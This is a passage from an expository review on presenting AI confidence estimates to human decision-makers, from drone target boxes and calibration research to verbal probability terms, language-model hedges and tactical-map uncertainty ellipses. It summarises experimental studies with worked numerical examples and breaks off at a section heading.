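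The operator can often take a second look before deciding whether to report a box. Suppose the loss is 1 for a miss, 9 for a false alarm and 0.3 for another drone pass, which settles the question. For the box marked 62%, the expected loss is 0.62 from ignoring it and 3.42 from reporting it, so the extra pass is the best choice. The same is true of every box between 30% and about 97%. If the loss from the pass were more than 0.9, it would never be worth making.

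Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) point out in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a fixed threshold is the best rule for a calibrated figure if the decision depends on that figure alone. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that a calibrated probability is sufficient on its own only for someone who has no information beyond the model's. Operators usually know more, or at least have their own view of the situation.

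That view changes how high the machine's figure has to be. Suppose the operator's own judgement is right 70% of the time, whether or not there is a vehicle, and the operator's errors are independent of the machine's. A threshold of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If the operator also sees a vehicle, that multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the machine's figure only has to reach 79% (odds of 3.9 to 1). If the operator sees no vehicle, it has to reach 95% (21 to 1). A box marked 90% is therefore worth reporting only if the operator agrees with the label. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves more generally that the best rule is a cut-off on the machine's figure that depends on the person's own confidence, provided that the chance of a target never falls when both the person and the machine become more confident.

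If the operator and the machine judge from the same blurred image, multiplying their odds counts the same evidence twice. Nalisnick and colleagues tested a similar formula by combining people's labels for photographs with a neural network's probabilities. The best-calibrated version of the network never gave the best combined predictions. They also tested the formula on images of skin lesions, using simulated people. When the simulated people knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, and the network saw only the image, the best-calibrated network did give the best combined predictions.

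### Why a warning raises false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how an observer decides whether a target is present. In the standard model, summarized in *Beyond detection rate*, the observer reports a target when the evidence exceeds a criterion. Evidence tends to be stronger when there is a target, but an empty scene sometimes produces strong evidence and a real target sometimes produces weak evidence. Lowering the criterion catches more targets but also produces more false alarms. The observer's sensitivity, meaning how well the evidence separates targets from empty scenes, stays the same.

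A rational observer who learns that a target is likelier should lower the criterion. If π is the probability of a target before the observer looks, the evidence should count as enough when

(probability of this evidence with a target) / (probability of it without one) > (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − π) / π.

The right side falls as π rises. If the costs are equal and π is 20%, the evidence has to be four times as probable with a target as without one. If π is 60%, the evidence only has to be two-thirds as probable with a target as without one.

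The table shows the expected number of mistakes in 100 scenes, assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally serious, that the strength of evidence follows a normal distribution, and that its average is two standard deviations higher when there is a target.

| Scenes with a target | Criterion suited to | False alarms | Misses | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 3.6 | 7.6 | 11.2 |
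| 60 | 20% | 1.8 | 22.8 | 24.6 |
| 60 | 60% | 8.5 | 6.9 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 60% | 17.0 | 2.3 | 19.3 |

When an aid correctly warns that targets are present in 60% of scenes, an observer who lowers the criterion for reporting a target makes more false alarms (8.5 instead of 1.8) but fewer mistakes in total (15.4 instead of 24.6). A tester who counted only false alarms would conclude that the warning had done harm. In the last row, the warning is wrong and only 20% of scenes contain a target. The observer still lowers the criterion, which is sensible given the warning, and makes 19.3 mistakes instead of 11.2.

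People make more false alarms when an aid misleads them. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, participants searched medical images with and without marks from a computer. On images without a target, they made more false alarms when the computer's marks were wrong than when there were no marks. The number of false alarms did not depend on whether the researchers had stressed the aid's benefits or its drawbacks. An observer with good reason to trust the marks would also have made more false alarms, so the increase does not prove that the participants were careless.

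### When following the aid selectively pays off

Suppose an aid marks half its boxes 90% and the other half 60%, and both figures are accurate. The operator, working alone, is right on 70% of each half. An operator who always follows the aid is right on (90 + 60) / 2 = 75% of the boxes. An operator who follows it only on the boxes marked 90%, and judges the rest alone, is right on (90 + 70) / 2 = 80%. This is better than either the operator or the aid alone, although the confidence figure makes neither more accurate.

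The advantage depends on the accuracy of the figures and on where the operator is good:

| | Operator alone | Always follow the aid | Follow it only at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures accurate, operator right on 70% of each half | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Boxes marked 90% really 65% correct | 70% | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| Operator right on 80% of the boxes marked 90% and 60% of the others | 70% | 75% | 75% |
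| Operator right on 60% of the boxes marked 90% and 80% of the others | 70% | 75% | 85% |

If the boxes marked 90% are right only 65% of the time, an operator who sensibly uses the figures to decide when to follow the aid does worse than one who ignores the aid.

Even accurate figures can add nothing if the operator finds the same boxes easy and hard as the aid does, because the operator then takes over on the hard boxes but is no better at them than the aid. The gain over always following the aid is the share of boxes the operator takes over, multiplied by the operator's lead over the aid on those boxes. The figure therefore has to be accurate, and the operator and the aid have to make their mistakes on different cases. A designer can check both by measuring how accurate operators are, without help, at each level of the aid's confidence.

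Even when both are right on only 60% of the hard boxes, comparing their answers can help. If their errors are independent and each box has two possible labels, they agree on 52% of these boxes, and their shared answer is right 69% of the time. They disagree on the other 48%, where each is equally likely to be right. Another pass with the drone is most useful for the boxes where they disagree.

### The case for exaggerated confidence

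*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) challenged the assumption made so far that the best figure to show is an accurate one. Participants answered two-choice questions about paintings, city photographs, sarcasm in online comments and people's incomes. They gave a first answer on a sliding scale, saw advice presented as an AI's, and could then revise their answer. The advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants. It was roughly calibrated and was right on 78% to 90% of the questions, depending on the task, while people without advice were right on 64% to 73%.

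Earlier participants changed their response only about half the time after seeing the advice. The researchers modelled this behaviour and used the model to find a curve that raised the displayed confidence without changing the recommended answer. They then recruited 50 people for each task and randomly gave them either the original or the exaggerated figures. The exaggerated figures improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, they raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings, 1.7 for cities and 5.2 overall.

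The likely reason is that people were underusing advice that was better than their own judgement, and the exaggerated figures made them follow it more. That helps only while the advice is clearly better. In the researchers' simulations, the gain from exaggeration was 3.1 points when the advice was right 85% of the time, 1.9 points at 79% and 0.7 at 75%. Exaggeration can also remove the benefit of following advice selectively. If the aid in the worked example marked its 60% boxes as 85%, an operator who is right 70% of the time unaided would have reason to follow it every time, and would be right on 75% of the boxes instead of 80%.

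Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found that overstating the AI's confidence did harm when the AI was less accurate. Their 126 participants chose which of three cities a photograph showed, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Depending on the group, the AI's stated confidence averaged 60% (underconfident), 70% (calibrated) or 80% (overconfident). Seeing the advice raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points with calibrated figures, 7.2 with overconfident figures and 6.5 with underconfident figures. Only about a quarter of the participants shown overconfident figures noticed that the figures were too high.

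The researchers repeated the study with another 126 people, this time giving feedback and telling participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognized the problem. But they also lost trust in the AI's answers and rejected more of its correct advice, so the results were no better overall. A warning may therefore not make up for a miscalibrated confidence figure.

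Operators who find out quickly whether the machine was right may learn to discount exaggerated confidence. Li and Steyvers (*Learning to Trust*, 2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI's answers were correct from its stated confidence, with feedback after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, and the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. According to the researchers' model, people at first took a stated 50% to mean about 65%, and by the end about 13%. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions, so their participants had little chance to adapt. An exaggerated display could therefore lose its benefit as operators gained experience, and leave them distrusting the figures even after the exaggeration was corrected. Where operators seldom learn whether the machine was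 right, the benefit might last, but the exaggeration would also keep causing errors.

### Correcting for how people read probabilities

A milder proposal is to adjust the figures for how people read them. Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tried to cancel this distortion by making the displayed figures more extreme. Their formula turns a calibrated 80% into about 94% and a calibrated 10% into about 5%.

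They tested it with 150 people who decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of rain, and 175 who decided whether to approve loans. Each person saw 20 cases with one of five kinds of figure, including uncalibrated figures, calibrated figures, and calibrated figures with the correction. Calibration alone changed neither people's trust nor how closely their decisions followed the figures. The uncalibrated figures were off by only 6 to 9 percentage points on average, which would be hard to notice in 20 cases. Adding the correction to the calibrated figures left trust unchanged but raised the correlation between the model's predictions and people's decisions. The study did not measure whether the decisions were better, and a higher correlation does not guarantee that they were.

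Adjusting the displayed figures to offset how an operator misreads them is risky if the operator has a rule for acting on them. Suppose a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, so the unit reports only boxes marked 90% or more. Take 100 boxes that are each 80% likely to contain a vehicle. If the display shows the calibrated 80%, the operator ignores them all and misses about 80 vehicles. If it shows an adjusted 94%, the operator reports them all and raises about 20 false alarms, which are as bad as 180 misses. The adjustment helps only if the operator reads 94% as 80%, which an operator who compares the number with a written threshold won't do.

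There is also an ethical objection to exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their altered figures can mislead users and describe their methods as unsuitable for practical use at present. Their result is good evidence that people underuse accurate advice, but a designer can address this without changing the probability, for example by training operators or displaying a recommended action beside the figure.

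### Matching the machine's confidence to the operator's

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez have a different objection to ordinary calibration. They proved that a figure can be perfectly calibrated and still prevent good decisions by a person who always trusts higher figures more. The following invented example shows how. The four kinds of case are equally common, and the entries are the true shares of boxes that contain vehicles:

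| | Machine's figure 60% | Machine's figure 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Operator doubtful | 30% | 90% |
| Operator confident | 90% | 70% |

Each column averages to the machine's figure, so the machine is calibrated. But when the operator is confident, a higher figure means a vehicle is less likely. This could happen if the objects that look most like vehicles to both the machine and the operator are decoys. With a threshold of 0.8, a confident operator should report the boxes marked 60% and ignore those marked 80%, which few people would think to do.

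The proposed remedy is human-alignment, the condition that the chance of a target never falls as both the person and the machine become more confident. One way to achieve it is to calibrate the machine's figures separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the display would then show 30%, 90%, 90% or 70%, and the ordinary threshold would work again. But this method requires operators to give their own judgement before they see a figure, and developers to have enough labelled cases at every level of operator confidence.

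To see whether this matters in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 answers from 471 Americans in four tasks designed by Vodrahalli's team. People raised their confidence more when the AI's confidence figure was higher. But people with advice did better than the AI alone only in the city task, where alignment was best. The tasks also differ in many other ways, and the two researchers advise caution.

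*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played a card game. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. The player then saw the AI's probability of red and could change the guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in the three main groups, but the researchers varied how well its confidence aligned with the players' own by biasing which cards they saw. When a player's first guess was not the best one, the player switched to the best one more often in the better-aligned groups, by at least 15 percentage points.

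That comparison changed what people knew, which a display designer usually cannot do. A fourth group tested the remedy. These players saw cards with the same bias as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's figures to match the players' confidence. This improved the rate of best guesses by only about 2 points. The researchers expect a larger gain with finer adjustments or more calibration data, but nobody has yet shown one in this game.

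Alignment may also make it easier to learn how to use a display. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared how fast an idealized learner could find the best decision rule with and without alignment. Without it, a learner with four levels of personal confidence and ten possible machine figures has to learn about 40 combinations separately. Perfect alignment reduces the task to finding four cut-offs, one for each level of personal confidence. Their proof assumes that the learner finds out the truth after every decision, but an operator may not.

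### Inaccurate figures for training

A deliberately inaccurate figure may be useful in training. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. They all practised with the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original figures, which were too cautious for its accuracy, another saw calibrated figures, and a third saw only its labels.

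When the novices later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the cautious figures had become better calibrated. Their calibration error, measured as an average squared gap, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, but their accuracy improved no more than that of the other groups. They had become less certain in general without learning which cells to doubt more. Most novices had started out very overconfident, and the calibrated AI gave them no example of caution because its confidence was justifiably high on most answers.

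This result does not support exaggerating the AI's confidence, because the figures that helped understated its accuracy, and they helped only after the AI was gone. The researchers also reject secret changes to a model's stated uncertainty. They recommend that designers keep the calibrated probability available and disclose any altered figure they use for teaching.

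## Confidence stated in numbers and words

A display can present the same estimate as "62%", "62 in 100", "likely" or a yellow light. Operators interpret these formats differently, and some misread even the percentage.

### What the percentage refers to

People often misunderstand what a percentage refers to. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, describe a German survey in which most respondents took a 30% chance of rain to mean that it would rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. An operator who sees "vehicle 62%" could similarly think that 62% of the vehicle is visible, or that the shape is a 62% match for a stored picture. The longer label "62% chance that this box contains a vehicle" makes such mistakes less likely.

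The wording of a probability can affect decisions even when the meaning is the same. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Perils of Being the Decider* describes an experiment, from an article by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, in which participants decided whether to salt roads before a cold night. They were much more likely to salt the roads when the forecast gave a 90% chance of freezing than when it gave a 10% chance of not freezing. Operators might also react differently to "90% vehicle" and "10% false alarm", so a display should use one wording throughout, preferably the one in the unit's rules.

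Decimals also create false precision. A figure of 62.4% suggests that the software's makers can tell it from 62.5%. To know a rate near 80% to within even half a percentage point, testers need about 25,000 labelled boxes, far more than most makers have. The tests usually justify steps no finer than five or ten points. The software can still sort the boxes by their unrounded scores, since the order may be informative even when the exact percentages are not.

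### Percentages and frequencies

Psychologists often recommend frequencies, such as "8 of 10", because people make fewer errors when they reason with counts. There is less evidence from confidence displays. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024), 50 people without medical training judged whether 15 skin images showed cancer. They answered first, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on 12 of the images. Depending on the group, its answer came with no confidence figure, an uncalibrated percentage, a calibrated percentage or a sentence that gave the calibrated figure as a frequency.

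Participants in the frequency group who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer more often when its confidence was high, but the other groups showed no such pattern. No format protected people from bad advice. Participants who had disagreed with a wrong answer switched to it in 8 of 18 cases without a confidence figure and in 12 of 21 with the frequency sentence, a difference that chance could explain. The frequency group also didn't report understanding the figures any better.

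Each group had only about a dozen people, and the frequency sentence misstated the AI's confidence. For an image with a calibrated confidence of 72%, participants read that in 100 similar samples the AI would predict 72 to be benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. A classifier that gives 100 images the same 72% for "benign" labels all 100 benign and is right on about 72. A reader who remembered only the 51 might think the AI was barely better than chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would respond to a simpler sentence, such as "of 100 boxes like this one, about 62 contain a vehicle". That sentence makes clear which cases the number describes, but it is too long to print beside twenty boxes.

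### Reading a probability as a certain outcome

Some readers do not notice that they are looking at a probability. Joslyn and Savelli call this the deterministic construal error. They showed people temperature forecasts with a bracket around the expected value, marking the range that had an 80% chance of containing the temperature. Although a key explained this, 36% of participants took the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. The mistake affected their decisions about whether to issue heat or freeze warnings.

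The researchers tried dashed lines, blurred ends and a key inside the drawing, but people kept making the error at about the same rate. When text replaced the drawing, 94% identified the temperatures correctly. In another study that Joslyn and Savelli cite, a third of professional weather forecasters made a similar mistake, reading a deeper colour on a map as more rain when it meant a higher probability of rain.

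They think people make this error because one outcome is easier to think about than several outcomes with probabilities, and because the decision is usually yes or no anyway. They also point out that most experiments cannot detect the error, because the researchers tell participants beforehand that the display shows uncertainty. Any test of a confidence display that begins by explaining the figures has the same problem.

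A solid box labeled "vehicle" on a drone feed looks certain, and an operator may give little weight to the small "62%" beside it. A commander who counts ten such boxes as ten vehicles will on average count about four too many. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten boxes contain vehicles is below 1%.

People can nevertheless make good use of probabilities. In *Decisions With Uncertainty*, Joslyn and LeClerc draw encouraging conclusions from research that compares people who have uncertainty information with people who lack it, rather than with a rational ideal. In their forecasting experiments, numerical probabilities led to economically better decisions and more trust than single-value forecasts, and reduced the harm done by wrong forecasts. Later work from the same laboratory found benefits for people with and without a college education. A box with no confidence figure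 resembles a single-value forecast, so these results favour showing the number, provided operators recognize it as a probability.

### Words of probability

Many people find words more natural than numbers, and words are easy to pass on by radio. But readers disagree about what the words mean. In research that Joslyn and Savelli cite, people took "likely" to mean anywhere between 50% and 99%, while "possible" had two common readings, one near 5% and the other near 55%.

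Intelligence services have tried to standardize expressions of probability by fixing each term to a numerical range. On the British list, for example, "realistic possibility" means 40% to 50%. The United States and NATO have their own lists, and the same term can have a different range in each.

Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested such words on 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Each participant saw three charts, each with 12 people linked to a central point, and estimated how likely each person was to belong to an insurgent group. On one chart, the links carried English words from the official lists. On the other two, the links varied in darkness or thickness. These are some of the median readings of the words, beside the midpoints of the official ranges:

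| Term | Participants' median | British list | NATO list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 30% | 2.5% | – |
| Highly unlikely | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Unlikely | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 45% | – |
| Likely | 70% | 65% | 75% |
| Highly likely | 85% | 85% | 95% |

Several terms worked well, but "remote chance" did not. The British list ranks it below "highly unlikely", yet its median reading was three times as high, and individual readings ran from 5% to 65%. Participants also read "realistic possibility" as more likely than not, which the British list rules out. Dhami and colleagues recommend dropping that phrase and mention that the head of one Canadian military intelligence unit banned it.

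Showing likelihood by the darkness or thickness of a line worked no better than stating it in words. Four links appeared twice on each chart, and participants gave both copies the same estimate 84% of the time for words, 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness. Only the difference between words and thickness was statistically significant, and it was small in practice. Estimates for the two copies differed by an average of 3 percentage points for words and 5 for thickness. Words had an advantage in this test because a reader can easily see that "likely" appears twice on a chart but may not notice that two lines have the same width. Participants disagreed widely with each other in all three formats, and the highest and lowest estimates for a given word or line were on average more than 50 points apart. The researchers did not test numbers.

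The participants were reading a foreign language and had no table of official ranges, so trained readers may do better than these results suggest. But Dhami and colleagues report that English-speaking analysts also interpret extreme terms as closer to the middle of the scale, and that translating the terms into Dutch does not remove the problem. In other fields, printing the range in brackets after the word has helped moderately, though some readers ignore it. Another approach is to measure how people read many phrases and keep only those whose readings barely overlap.

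### How finely to divide the scale

Traffic-light displays, like labels such as "low" and "high", divide the confidence scale into a few bands. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared them with decimal scores. The 104 participants played customer-service staff answering ten emails, and for each email they chose one of eight prepared replies ranked by an AI. Self-rated task load averaged 31.9 out of 100 among the 51 people who saw traffic lights and 27.3 among the 53 who saw decimals, but the difference was not significant.

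On two of the emails, the AI ranked a wrong reply first and the right one second:

| Scores of first and second reply | Colours | Correct with colours | Correct with decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 43 of 51 (84%) | 51 of 53 (96%) |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Both yellow | 45 of 51 (88%) | 35 of 53 (66%) |

The researchers think this happened because the colours misrepresented the gaps between the numbers. Yellow and red made 0.50 and 0.24 look too far apart, which may have put people off the right reply. Two yellow lights made 0.57 and 0.43 look alike, so people had to decide for themselves, whereas the decimals still showed a clear favourite.

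This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because the researchers did not control how difficult the emails were. People shown decimals did better when the wrong reply led by 0.26 than when it led by 0.14, the opposite of what one would expect if the scores alone had guided them. The two groups also differed on a third email, for which the AI was right, and the researchers could not explain that difference. None of the three differences would remain significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons.

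Bands do discard information, however. Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 7 and a miss a penalty of 3, so the operator should report boxes above 70%. The display colours everything between 50% and 80% yellow, and of 100 yellow boxes, half are at 60% and half at 78%. An operator who sees the numbers ignores the first half and reports the second, for an expected total penalty of 167. An operator who sees only yellow has to treat all 100 alike, and does best by ignoring them, for an expected total of 207. If the colour changed at 70% instead, the operator could separate the two groups and the expected total would again be 167.

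Designers should therefore put boundaries where the recommended action changes, not at round numbers. Even well-placed boundaries suit only one set of consequences for mistakes. They are also a problem when operators have their own evidence, because that evidence raises or lowers the figure they need before acting, and a single "above 90%" band does not show whether a box meets the new figure.

Adding levels helps only if readers can tell them apart and tests can show that they differ. In the Dutch study, "remote chance" and "unlikely" had the same median, so the eight terms produced fewer than eight distinct levels. With only 50 labelled cases per level, bands much narrower than twenty points would imply more precision than the tests support. Colours can also be ambiguous, since a red box on a target display could mean a doubtful detection or a dangerous vehicle.

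### Hedging phrases from language models

A language model can express doubt in the wording of its answer. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. They did so 4% of the time for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". All the rates are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, but the drop to 4% is too large for that. Because people so rarely relied on answers that began with "I'm not sure", the phrase is a poor way to express moderate confidence, such as 62%.

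In Kim, Liao and colleagues' *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), 404 people answered eight medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half. People with no AI did best, answering 74% correctly. Those whose AI never hedged were right 64% of the time, compared with 73% when half its answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" raised accuracy to 68%, which was not a significant improvement. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hedge, so the study does not establish that first-person wording works better. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system.

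The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. Hedges could still help because the AI was wrong often enough for general suspicion to improve people's accuracy. In the group with first-person hedges, when the AI was wrong, participants still answered correctly 52% of the time if its answer was hedged and 44% if it was not. When the AI was right, hedging lowered their accuracy from 92% to 89%. If people reacted the same way to a better AI, random hedging would stop helping once the AI was right about 74% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, it would lower people's accuracy on the hedged answers by about two points.

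A useful hedge must appear mainly on wrong answers, but language models do not reliably hedge this way. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites findings that models often use uncertainty phrases, but that these do not reliably track the models' underlying certainty. Asking for a number may not help. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

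Developers can use a separate measure of an agent's confidence to choose the phrase that expresses it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this with a table based on how people interpret 35 common expressions. This gives each phrase a sensible average meaning, but an individual reader's interpretation may be far from that average.

### Matching the format to the task

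An operator who has to apply a written threshold, or combine the machine's estimate with other evidence, needs a rounded percentage with a label that names the event. Frequency sentences fit better in training and briefings, where people have time to read them and can learn what the percentages on the display mean. Over the radio, a speaker can give both the word and the figure, as in "likely, about 70%". Colours are enough for quick sorting if each one has its own action, such as "report", "look again" or "ignore". Hedges are most natural in a conversation about one answer at a time, but an important answer should also include a figure.

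No format can make up for a confidence estimate that fails to separate right outputs from wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 210 people judge recorded moves by an AI placing puzzle pieces on someone else's instructions. Participants who saw only the AI's original messages accepted 78% of the wrong moves. Another group saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely and included a hedge when the researchers knew the move was wrong. That group accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

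A working system cannot identify which of its moves are wrong. When the researchers used the model's own uncertainty to decide where to put the same hedge, that uncertainty detected errors barely better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55). People still deferred to the hedges but did not make better decisions.

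## Uncertainty drawn on tactical displays

A tactical display is a map or radar picture with symbols for friendly, hostile and unidentified objects. An object's identity can be uncertain, and so can its current or future position. A radar operator may know an aircraft's position to within 100 metres but not which side it belongs to. A submarine crew may be sure they hear an enemy vessel but not know whether it is 5 or 15 kilometres away. Uncertainty about identity is a probability for each possible type, so it belongs on or beside the symbol, while uncertainty about position covers an area that designers can draw on the map.

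### What an object is

A display can show doubt about a contact's identity by altering its symbol. Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, degraded the icons for hostile and friendly radar contacts or blended them into each other. One series of icons ran from hostile to friendly in 13 steps, according to *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for the Australian military.

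Participants could put the icons in order of certainty. They then identified contacts on a simulated radar screen that showed degraded icons, clear icons with numerical probabilities, or degraded icons with probabilities. They did better with degraded icons alone on some measures and equally well on the others. Chung and Wark suggest that adding numbers may have overloaded people. Every version gave the probability in some form, so the experiment doesn't show how much people gained from seeing it.

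In *Displaying uncertainty*, Bisantz and colleagues (2005) had people buy simulated stocks whose chance of a profit appeared as a blurred or coloured icon, a phrase, a number or a combination of these. The format made little difference, but people did better when the scale had more and smaller steps. In *Transparent Risks*, Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2024) add that when the steps were wide, people bought more cautiously from pictures than from numbers, and that this difference shrank as the steps narrowed. In a further experiment, participants recorded which probabilities each icon, phrase or number could stand for. Their readings were similar across formats and participants, whereas the Dutch analysts had disagreed widely about both words and lines.

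Bisantz, Cao and colleagues (2011) used a missile-defence game to compare displays in *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*. Players decided whether to destroy moving objects before they reached a city, without knowing which were missiles and which were birds or planes. One display showed a solid icon of the most likely type. Another showed the same icon, but its transparency indicated how uncertain the type was. A third showed only a missile icon, whose transparency indicated the probability that the object was a missile. In a fourth condition, players could switch between the displays. Some icons also had numerical probabilities beside them. According to a blog summary, *Comparing uncertainty visualizations* (2014), the participants were 24 people aged 19 to 32, who had 5 to 20 seconds for each object.

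Players scored highest when they could switch between displays. According to the paper, showing probabilities as numbers had little effect, but the blog summary reports that it raised scores. When players could see probabilities in any form, they fired when objects were further from the city and less likely to be missiles. Whether that was wise depends on how bad it is to shoot down a harmless plane compared with letting a missile through.

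The choice of icon matters for the same reason. Suppose an object has a 45% chance of being a plane, 30% of being a missile and 25% of being a bird. A display that shows only the most likely type will show a plane. But if letting a missile through is nine times as bad as destroying something harmless, players should fire at anything with more than a 10% chance of being a missile. Displaying the missile probability gives them the number they need, whereas making the plane icon transparent shows only that the object may not be a plane.

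The target-recognition system that Lafontaine describes sends its detections to the Android Tactical Assault Kit, a digital map that US soldiers already carry. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) tested two ways to show identity probabilities on such a map during a simulated battle: a label beside each target, or a dot that gave the details only when the user hovered over it. The researchers paused the battle at decision points to test users' situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening and what was likely to happen next. The labels produced the best awareness, and users read all the relevant probabilities because they did not have to hover.

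The paper first appeared in the proceedings of West Point's *GEN Donald R. Keith Memorial Capstone Conference*, a forum for undergraduate projects. It had a small sample and compared only two designs. The result is plausible because people often skip information that takes an extra step to reach. However, it leaves open what to do on a map with fifty targets, where the labels might hide each other.

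### Where an object is

Tactical displays usually show uncertainty about an object's position as an ellipse around the estimate. Submariners call this ellipse an area of uncertainty. It can be calculated from a tracking filter's error covariance matrix. Suppose the east and north errors each have a variance of 2.5 square kilometres, and their covariance is 1.5. Because the covariance is positive, an object further east than estimated is probably also further north, so the ellipse is longest from south-west to north-east. The variance is 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 in that direction and 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 across it, so the standard errors are 2 km and 1 km. The two directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the two variances are its eigenvalues.

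If the errors follow a normal distribution, the ellipse that contains the object with probability P is the set of points x for which

(x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m) = −2 ln(1 − P),

where m is the estimated position and Σ the covariance matrix. Its half-length and half-width are the two standard errors multiplied by the square root of the right-hand side. The designer has to choose P, and the choice has a large effect on the drawing:

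| Chance that the object is inside | Half-length | Half-width | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 km | 1.2 km | 9 km² |
| 66% | 2.9 km | 1.5 km | 14 km² |
| 90% | 4.3 km | 2.1 km | 29 km² |
| 99% | 6.1 km | 3.0 km | 58 km² |

All four ellipses describe the same knowledge about the same object.

Submarine officers routinely work with this kind of uncertainty because passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction of a noise but not the range, course or speed of the vessel that made it. Different algorithms produce different estimates of these, which usually converge as the submarine manoeuvres and collects more data. An officer who fires too early may miss, but waiting too long may let the other vessel detect the submarine or leave the area.

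Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2013), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, asked 15 officers who taught at the US Submarine School to decide when they knew enough to fire a torpedo. The seven who taught skills needed for the task, such as tactics, counted as experts; the other eight taught subjects such as navigation. Each officer worked through two simulated encounters, one with possible solutions listed in a table and one with them drawn on maps and plots.

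The officers' torpedoes would have hit 80% of the time with the drawings and 62% with the table. The benefit was significant only for the non-experts, who reached 75% with the drawings. The experts did equally well with either display, with an overall rate of 84%. The officers thought aloud as they worked, and a slightly larger share of their remarks involved mental calculation or inference with the table (31%) than with the drawings (27%). Decisions took an average of 695 seconds with the table and 582 with the drawings, but times varied so much that the difference was not significant.

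The researchers explain the benefit with what they call the representation match hypothesis, which is that people do better when the form of the uncertainty display matches the form of the problem. An area on a map suits a question about where something is, a timeline suits a question about when something will happen, and numbers suit a calculation. With a matching display, people don't have to convert one form into another. Two earlier experiments that Kirschenbaum and colleagues cite fit this idea. In one, people located submarines more accurately with an ellipse than with a text description. In the other, people judged when a ship would reach a pier, and under the hardest conditions an animation helped them while spatial and numerical displays did not.

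The 2013 results provide weaker support than they first appear to. One of the drawings graded every possible solution, while the table listed only the most likely ones, and this extra information alone could have helped the non-experts. The paper also reports 27 hits and 10 misses, although 15 officers with two encounters each should have produced 30 results. The gap between 80% and 62% amounts to about three hits in 30 attempts, which could easily be due to chance.

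Chung and Wark describe an experiment with similar results. Marines from combat operations centres studied a ground battle in which the enemy's expected future position appeared as a blob, as a series of arrows, or not at all. Those who saw blobs or arrows later recalled the direction and distance of that position better. But the others had to work out the enemy's plan from other information, so the benefit may have come from seeing a prediction rather than from seeing how uncertain it was.

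### How boundaries mislead

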